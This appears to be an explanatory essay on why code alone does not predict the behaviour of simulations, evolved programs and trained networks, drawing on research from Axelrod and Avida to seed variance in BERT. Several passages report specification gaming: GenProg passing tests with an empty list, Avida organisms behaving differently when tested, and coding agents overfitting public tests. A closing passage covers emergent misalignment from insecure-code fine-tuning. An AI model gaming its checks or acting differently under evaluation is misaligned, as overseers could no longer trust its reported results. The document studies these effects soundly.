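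The rewriting also revealed that Axelrod's article does not specify how the program keeps the population at 20, and that its selection rule is ambiguous when all agents have the same score. Such ties are common when nobody offends, and Galan and Izquierdo report that handling them differently can change the long-term results significantly. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard format for describing models. It requires authors to list the kinds of agent, the order of events, the starting state and every sub-procedure. Such a description helps a second programmer build the same model, but a reader still has to run the model to learn the outcome.

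### Do two programs contain the same model?

If small differences in code can matter so much, it is hard to tell whether two programs are versions of one model. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tried to settle this for two programs in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), using a procedure they called docking. One program was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, which had about 1,500 lines of code. The other, Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, had about 20,000 lines and simulated a society whose agents move, eat, trade, fight and fall ill.

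In Axelrod's culture model, each square of a grid holds a village with, for example, five attributes, such as its style of dress. The program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute at random. If the two villages agree on that attribute, the first copies from the second another attribute on which they differ. Two villages that share three of five attributes therefore interact with a probability of 3/5, and two that share none never interact. The run stops when all neighbours are either identical or completely different. Every interaction makes the two villages more alike, but several distinct cultural regions may survive. The number of surviving regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger, which surprised the researchers.

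To test whether Sugarscape could reproduce the results of Axelrod's model, Epstein and Axtell stopped its agents from moving, put one on every square, limited their sight to four neighbours and replaced their rule for cultural change with Axelrod's. They worked from a draft of his article, but needed to meet him to clear up ambiguities. They then compared ten runs of each program under each of nine combinations of settings. In five of the nine, both programs always ended with a single region. In the other four, a statistical test found no significant difference, although with so few runs it could detect only fairly large differences.

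The team knowingly left one discrepancy in place. Sugarscape activated every agent once before starting again, while Axelrod's program drew an agent at random each time, so some agents acted twice before others had acted once. The researchers had judged the difference too small to matter, but they report that it had consequences.

### Agents that learn

In all these models, the programmer writes the rules for how an agent behaves in each situation. If the agents learn, the code doesn't contain those rules either. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, using a game called Gathering. Two players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. A new apple appears in the same place after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, which earns no points, but a player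 hit twice leaves the game for a set time.

Each player had its own small neural network, which estimated the future reward, Q, of each of eight actions. The learning rule was

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is what the player sees, a is the action it takes, r is the reward it receives, and s′ is what it sees next. The rule moves the old estimate a small step, α, towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next situation. The factor γ, normally 0.99, reduces the value of later rewards. The formula has no term for apples, beams or rivals.

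The researchers trained pairs of players for 40 million steps under different delays and measured how often they fired while both were in the game. The players learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time, and they fired less when apples returned quickly and removals were short. The learning code was identical throughout, and only two numbers describing the environment changed. The difference in firing usually appeared early in training and persisted.

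The learner's settings also affected behaviour, but the direction of the effect depended on the game. In Gathering, larger networks made the players more aggressive. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it, and larger networks led to more cooperation. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game: aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples, and hunting together rather than alone.

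These networks had two layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards. But researchers still use games of this kind, and *SocialJax (2025)* provides a suite of them for testing newer methods.

### Conventions among language models

Recent experiments use language models that are already trained as the agents. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of one model. The program repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt describes the game and the agent's last five encounters, but does not mention a wider population or a common goal.

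With each of the four models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, the whole population settled on a single letter. With three of them, this happened by round 15. A population of 200 agents also reached agreement. The rules of the game favour no letter, but populations settled on some letters far more often than others.

In some cases, the individual agents had a favourite from the start. To separate this from the effect of interaction, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials without memory, Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically compatible with no preference. By the third encounter the figure was 56.3 per cent, and populations then tended to settle on M.

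The cause was an asymmetry in how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. A test of 10,000 first moves cannot rule out a very slight initial preference, but an asymmetry of this size appears only once an agent has a history. Testing agents individually and without memory would therefore not have revealed it.

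Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always gave the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the others were using. Populations of Llama 3.1 that began in full agreement on the weaker letter switched to the other one without any such agents.

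## What happens when selection, not a programmer, writes the behaviour?

When an evolutionary program repeats its cycle of copying, mutation and selection, each change that spreads becomes the basis for later ones. After thousands of rounds, the population may do things that no line of the program describes.

Programmers arrange the selection in two main ways, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares to horse breeding and natural selection. In the first, a fitness function scores each candidate. The second has no score. Small programs copy their own instructions and share a limited supply of memory or processor time, so those that copy themselves faster become more numerous.

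### Avida: one simulator, different rewards

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how a complicated ability can arise in small steps. Their simulator, Avida, runs self-copying programs and rewards them according to a table that the experimenter can change.

Each organism in Avida is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, with a simulated processor that executes them. A run starts with 3,600 identical copies of an ancestor on a grid. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copy the organism and 35 do nothing. When an organism divides, its offspring takes over the parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and the previous occupant dies.

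When an organism copies its genome (its full list of instructions), each instruction has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another, and the copy has a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. For the ancestor, this averages 0.225 mutations per copy. Each run lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's speed.

Each instruction an organism executes uses one unit of energy, so an organism with more energy copies itself sooner. The simulator gives each organism energy in proportion to its genome length multiplied by its merit, a number that rises when the organism performs a logic function. To perform one, the organism reads one or two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs another. If all 32 output digits are correct, the simulator multiplies the organism's merit by a fixed factor, but only once for each function in the organism's life.

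| Function | Fewest nand operations needed | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 1. For two digits a and b, one way to build EQU is

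p = a nand b, q = a nand p, r = b nand p, s = q nand r, t = s nand s

If a and b are both 1, then p is 0, q and r are 1, s is 0, and the result t is 1. If a is 1 and b is 0, then p is 1, q is 0, r and s are 1, and t is 0. An organism must also read the inputs, hold the intermediate results in the right places and output t. The shortest program the researchers could write for this has 19 instructions and does not copy itself. No single mutation of the ancestor produces even the easiest function.

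The researchers ran the same simulator with different reward tables:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row pools 36 tables, which cover every way of leaving out one or two simpler functions. Each table was tested with ten populations. EQU evolved at least once under every table, so no particular simpler function was necessary. Chance could explain the difference between 46 and 34 per cent, but not between 46 per cent and zero.

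None of the populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tried more genomes than the populations rewarded for all nine functions, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. They also tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations. Both totals are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection does not preserve the partial solutions that EQU could be built from.

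The reward for EQU was the same in all of these experiments, so someone who read the simulator's code and checked only that EQU earned a reward would have missed what decided the outcome. The complete table would have helped. Lenski and colleagues correctly expected EQU to evolve much less often without the simpler rewards, although their theory did not give them the 46 per cent figure. The runs in the first row differed only in their random seeds, so neither the code nor the table distinguishes the 23 populations that evolved EQU from the 27 that did not.

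The experimenters rewarded useful steps towards EQU, and their choice of rewards contributed something to its origin that the simulator's code did not contain. A critic might therefore object that they rigged the experiment, and this is partly right as an account of where EQU came from. Lenski and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory requires such steps.

### Reading an evolved organism

Since Avida's organisms are lists of simple instructions, a person can read every line of them. Working out how one performs EQU is harder.

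The researchers traced one population's line of descent from the ancestor to the most common organism at the end, and found 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111, in an organism with 60 instructions. To find out which instructions EQU needed, the researchers replaced each instruction in turn with a null instruction, which does nothing, and checked which functions the organism lost. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so a reader could not have picked out a separate block of code for EQU.

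One step before the first organism to perform EQU appeared, a mutation knocked out the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it lost that ability.

Other populations evolved other solutions. The first organisms to perform EQU in the 23 populations had between 49 and 356 instructions, and the null test suggested that EQU needed between 17 and 43 of them. The figure of 17 was suspicious because the researchers' own shortest program had 19 instructions. They found that the genome with the low count was partly redundant. If an organism has two interchangeable pieces of code, disabling either one leaves the other working, so the test counts neither as necessary, although the organism needs one of them. The test therefore gives only a minimum for the number of instructions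 needed. Disabling instructions in pairs would expose a simple duplicate, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly, and a genome of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The Avida populations that evolved EQU did what the experimenters meant to reward. But in many of the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected from researchers, the winners scored highly in ways nobody had intended.

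In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he used their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. When a tower topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a ten-metre tower averages half a metre per second without any moving parts. Any mutation that adds height raises the score at once, whereas walking requires coordinated limb movement. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to fall before the scoring began.

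A second case is GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers to be out of order. A test that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have excluded this solution. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind.

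Charles Ofria, a co-author of the Avida study, wanted to study how organisms become robust to mutations. To keep faster copying from confusing the results, he had his system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while but then rose anyway.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test as slow copiers and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. His filter had become part of the selection, because it deleted mutants that were fast in both places and spared those that were fast only outside the test.

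Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

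In each of these cases, the experimenter knew the scoring rule but had not foreseen everything that would score well. The explanations are easy to follow afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such results seem more predictable than they were. (Rewards can have similar unintended effects when developers train language models.)

The collection cannot show how common these surprises are. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose fitness functions had worked as planned had no reason to reply. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless call surprising outcomes ubiquitous, though they also propose a survey to measure how often researchers experience them. The Avida study does not have this weakness, since it reports how many of its 460 populations evolved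 EQU.

### Parasites without a fitness function

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulator with no fitness function. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes runs that each began with one self-copying program of 80 instructions, in a memory that usually had room for 60,000. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts to delete programs, generally the older ones and those that have caused the most errors. A program can write only to its own memory and to the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and execute other programs' instructions.

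Tierra's organisms use patterns of ones and zeros to find places in memory. A jump to 0011, for example, makes the processor search outwards for the complementary pattern, 1100, and continue from there. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the organism's end.

These two markers differ in only one digit, so a single mutation can turn the first into the second. The organism then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those 45 into its offspring, which therefore lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce in isolation. But when it calls the routine, the search for it continues into neighbouring memory, typically for 200 to 400 instructions. If a complete organism is within that distance, the offspring's processor executes the neighbour's copying routine. That processor still holds the offspring's address and length, so the routine copies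 the offspring.

Ray called these short organisms parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Hosts then evolved resistance to them, and later parasites overcame it. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and gives it the hyper-parasite's address and length, so the processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on.

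Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and designed it only to copy itself. He told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that he had no idea all these types would appear. But the code did determine what was possible. Anyone can read the rule that lets organisms execute one another's instructions, and Ray notes in his article that the operating system and the instruction set determine whether relationships such as parasitism can arise.

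The settings partly determine which organisms prosper. Tierra gives each organism processor time in proportion to its length raised to a power that the user chooses. Ray found many small parasites when this setting favoured small organisms, and in one run that favoured large ones, genomes grew beyond 23,000 instructions. An organism's success also depends on which others are present. When hosts become scarce, most parasites cannot find a copying routine and die out, and the hosts then recover. The settings alone are therefore not enough to predict which organisms will do well, because that changes with the population.

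### A circuit that depended on its chip

Tierra's organisms run on a simulated computer, but Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip. The circuit depended on physical properties that the design file did not describe (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user sets by writing bits to the chip's memory. A string of 1,800 bits configured the 10-by-10 corner he used. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but he provided none. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

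Thompson started with 50 random strings. He loaded each one into the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. The best string went unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with recombination and an average of 2.7 mutations each. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

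To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of randomly chosen cells constant and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no path to the circuit's output in the circuit diagram, yet performance suffered when he held them constant. The damage was severe for one cell whose output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

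His test also had a problem like the one with redundancy in Avida. Fixing any one of certain corner cells had an effect too small for the automatic test to detect, but fixing them all together clearly harmed the circuit.

The complete 1,800-bit design omits some of the information that determines the circuit's behaviour, because selection acted on the real voltages in one piece of silicon. A reader who drew the full diagram from those bits could wrongly conclude that the unconnected cells are irrelevant, as they would be if the logic gates were ideal.

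In Thompson's measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range that occurred during its evolution, and made brief errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. This makes it less delicate than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the score of the former best circuit fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson describes a plan to evolve circuits on several chips at once, but reports no test on a second chip.

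### Evolved programs in ordinary code

Some recent systems evolve programs in common programming languages, using a language model to make the mutations. Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supply a description of the goal, a starting program, and a scoring function that the system cannot modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how the system then proposes and tests changes to Python code. The conditions of such a run include the language model, since its weights affect which changes it proposes.

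A program produced by selection is much easier to read than a list of weights, and users can restrict it further. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find models of how players behave in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and required every candidate to fit a fixed template with at most ten adjustable numbers. To get interpretable programs that would work for a wide range of problem sizes, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small sizes.

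Readable code can still mislead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activity. Late in the process, the best programs began to include comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect this came from one of their prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. Comments don't affect what a program does, so readers have to understand it from the code that runs. On test data, these programs improved on the starting program by less than the researchers had expected.

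*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the search as well as its results. The researchers recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, and had a language model classify every edit. The most common edits changed numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score added an outside software library, made the program more efficient or changed its structure. The finding about libraries is less certain, because that was the only category where the model's labels agreed poorly with a human check.

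About 30 per cent of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Each run had 100 iterations, but the median chain of parents from the best program back to the start was only six steps long for the mathematical tasks and four for the programming tasks. Someone with a complete record of the run could therefore read the final program's history quite quickly, but they could learn little about the many abandoned attempts from the program alone.

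A program can score highly without doing what its user wants. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, meaning that their programs had improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

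Flawed scoring functions cause the same problem as the tests in the sorting example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes conditions that must hold everywhere but are checked only at separate points. For example, a function that is required to be positive can pass even if it dips below zero between those points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. *EvoMaestro* (2026) adds that scientists who can judge ideas in their field may still need help connecting them with the generated code and its scores.

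Selection can also make results more alike. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They evolved each new program against all the earlier winners, and found that independent runs converged on similar behaviour. When runs converge like this, someone who has watched a few of them may be able to predict roughly how the next winner will behave, even if they could not have predicted it from the code of the evolutionary loop.

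## How much does a neural network change when its code stays the same?

Some experiments on neural networks resemble the Avida comparison of reward tables. Researchers keep the training program fixed, change one training condition and compare the finished models. They have varied the labels on the training examples, the random seed, the content of the fine-tuning data and the instructions that accompany that data.

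### True labels and random labels

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and its makers want it to generalise, that is, to label new pictures correctly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks on two versions of CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as ships and frogs. One version had the true labels. In the other, they gave each image a random label and kept it throughout training. They used the same step size and other settings for both versions.

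| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true / random labels | Test accuracy, true / random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 100% | 85.75% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% / 100% | 52.39% / 10.48% |

The networks that learned from random labels did no better on new images than blind guessing among ten classes, which is right 10 per cent of the time. But they had fitted their training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer.

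The source code alone cannot explain the 85.75 per cent, because the program that produced 9.78 per cent had the same architecture, the same method of adjusting the weights and every other feature of the code. It also reduced its training errors to zero. The explanation therefore has to include the data, in particular the relation between images and labels, which randomising the labels destroyed. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, errors on new images rose steadily with the share randomised.

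The result also ruled out a popular explanation for why these networks generalise. If a family of models is too limited to fit random labels, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern, and the model should generalise. These networks can fit random labels, so that argument does not apply to them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that they generalise well even though the family of models is not simple.

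Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. The network first combines an example's d numbers into a single score s, using weights that give every example a different score. We then number the examples from lowest score to highest and add n units. Unit j outputs max(s − bⱼ, 0), with the threshold bⱼ just below the score of example j. Example 1 activates only unit 1, example 2 activates units 1 and 2, and so on. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. We can therefore choose unit 1's weight to give example 1 its label, then unit 2's weight to give example 2 its label without changing the output for example 1, and continue through example n. For CIFAR10 this takes 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights, and each network in the table has more than a million.

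The code still matters. On identical images with true labels, test accuracy ranged from 52 to 86 per cent depending on the architecture. Some settings also limit what a network can memorise. The small AlexNet, for example, failed to fit the random labels when the researchers switched on weight decay, which penalises large weights. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images themselves, which can help or hurt when they later train on other images.

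### One hundred copies of BERT

Random labels are a drastic change to the training conditions. The smallest change available is a new random seed, which keeps the data, settings and program the same.

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained each copy to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every copy started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training examples. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the examples.

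On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences they had built to expose shortcuts. One group of items swaps subject and object. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these items the copies scored between 0 and 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

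A model can do well on the ordinary test with the crude rule that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. This rule fails on the swapped sentences. The ordinary data apparently contain too few such cases to penalise a copy that relies on the rule, so copies can end up relying on it to different degrees. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many stopping points with equally low loss, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a copy reaches.

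The copies differed in only a small part of their behaviour. Two copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the ordinary items on average, and on 72 per cent of those items all 100 copies were right or all were wrong. Scores on the second test were reasonably consistent in five of its six main categories.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently on data from other sources, the procedure provides no way to choose the right one.

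One of their examples is small enough to calculate. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when nobody is immune, and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D a day. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, this is 0.2. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. Early case counts cannot tell the two apart, but they imply very different epidemics. The share of the population that is infected at the peak is

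1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD

or about 30 per cent for the first pair and 4.5 per cent for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by gradient descent, the pair it returned depended on the value of D at which they had started the search.

They then looked for the same effect in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

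A larger classifier that had first been trained on a much bigger collection had lower disagreement on both counts, at 6 and 25 per cent. Its scores still varied much more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

Medical models gave weaker evidence. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a system that classifies skin conditions seemed to vary in accuracy on some skin types, but chance in the choice of test images could explain most of this. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

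D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but they differed in how they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the labels, so one would expect every copy to use them, and someone who knows the data well could foresee the fault. Underspecification is harder to foresee because the competing rules fit the data equally well and the seed determines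 which one the network learns.

### Seeds in newer models

BERT and ResNet-50 are old and small by current standards, and McCoy's copies all started from the same pre-trained weights. Later experiments repeated the pre-training too, or used larger models.

For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 versions of BERT from scratch with different random seeds. They wanted to distinguish findings about the training procedure from findings about one set of weights, because most research on BERT had used the single version Google published. On most tests, Google's version scored within the range of the 25 new ones. It beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions but did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. The new versions used slightly different settings and a newer copy of the training text, which may explain part of these differences.

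van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that predict the next piece of a text, as chatbots do. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At a given size, average accuracy was nearly the same for every seed, and the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same times. There were two exceptions among the 50 runs, both at the largest size, where the loss suddenly jumped during training and accuracy ended up unusually far from that of the other seeds.

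Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would do so by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, c is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

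A larger model can show the same contrast as BERT. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser with 2 billion weights on 460 hours of audiobooks, using six seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and which connections were randomly switched off during training. On new audiobook recordings, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst. In a version with 8 billion weights, the error rates from three seeds differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

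The seed also changed how much the system's error rate differed between groups of people. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual error bar for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how coarsely the model compresses sound. They found that the seed explained 85 per cent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, compared with 8 per cent for compression. Compression mattered more for the gaps by age and gender.

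When the researchers increased the training set to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the seed outweighed compression on only 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. Adding more data of the same kind had not helped, as the spread between seeds grew when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings. Their estimates rest on few runs, and they warn that their seed budgets are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

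A new seed can also overturn a conclusion about the training conditions. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that seemed to improve by 14 items on a 1,000-item test as its fine-tuning set grew. With three new seeds, the averages for the four training set sizes differed by only one item. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

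### What a new seed leaves alone

In most of these experiments the average score on the ordinary test barely moved.

| Model and number of seeds | Differences on the ordinary test | Differences elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 100 (McCoy and colleagues) | 1.2 points between best and worst | 66.2 points on swapped subjects and objects |
| ResNet-50, 50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | standard deviation of 0.11 points | standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images |
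| 2-billion-weight speech model, 6 (Ginjala and colleagues) | 0.04 points between best and worst | 8.57 points on volunteers' recordings |
| 8-billion-weight speech model, 3 (Ginjala and colleagues) | 0.06 points between best and worst | 2.66 points on volunteers' recordings |

The columns differ because training directly reduces errors on one kind of data. All the runs become good at that kind, but nothing in training pushes them to agree on inputs that those data do not cover. The right-hand column is somewhat selective, since researchers choose tests that they expect to reveal differences, and most of McCoy's categories varied little.

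The seed also seems to have little effect on which items are difficult. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* found that largely the same items were difficult for its fine-tuned models, and McCoy's 100 copies all failed on the same 526 items, some of which probably have wrong labels.

Overall accuracy can also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. In judging whether a film review was positive, the model's accuracy averaged 95.7 per cent, and two runs gave the same answer 98.1 per cent of the time. In choosing the likelier of two causes or effects, its accuracy averaged 73.2 per cent with a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, and two runs agreed on only 67.6 per cent of the items. Zhou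 and colleagues suggest that small training sets are part of the reason, but they found only a weak link between training set size and the spread.

One ordinary training run is therefore often enough to predict the next run's average score quite accurately. It is much less useful for predicting how the next model will answer a borderline question, whether it will use a shortcut, or how accurate it will be on unfamiliar inputs. These results come from models much smaller than current commercial ones, which would be very expensive to retrain many times.

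### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that the effects of fine-tuning can spread far beyond the subject of its examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, describes how they fine-tuned several language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means only that the broad misbehaviour was not in the examples. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family.

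Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other models on secure code to check whether any fine-tuning on code might have damaged the first ones. The models trained on secure code did not misbehave.

Another control kept the insecure code and changed the reason for it. Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the assistant returns one that lets anyone read the whole database by typing a database command in place of a name. If the assistant does not mention the flaw, it has harmed a user who trusted it. In the control, the user asks for insecure code to teach people about security, so the assistant's code is what the user wanted. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the change, and a person who inspected only the assistant's side of the training examples would have missed the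 difference.

Fine-tuning on harmless content can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect. This result would have been hard to predict from reading the examples, let alone the training program.

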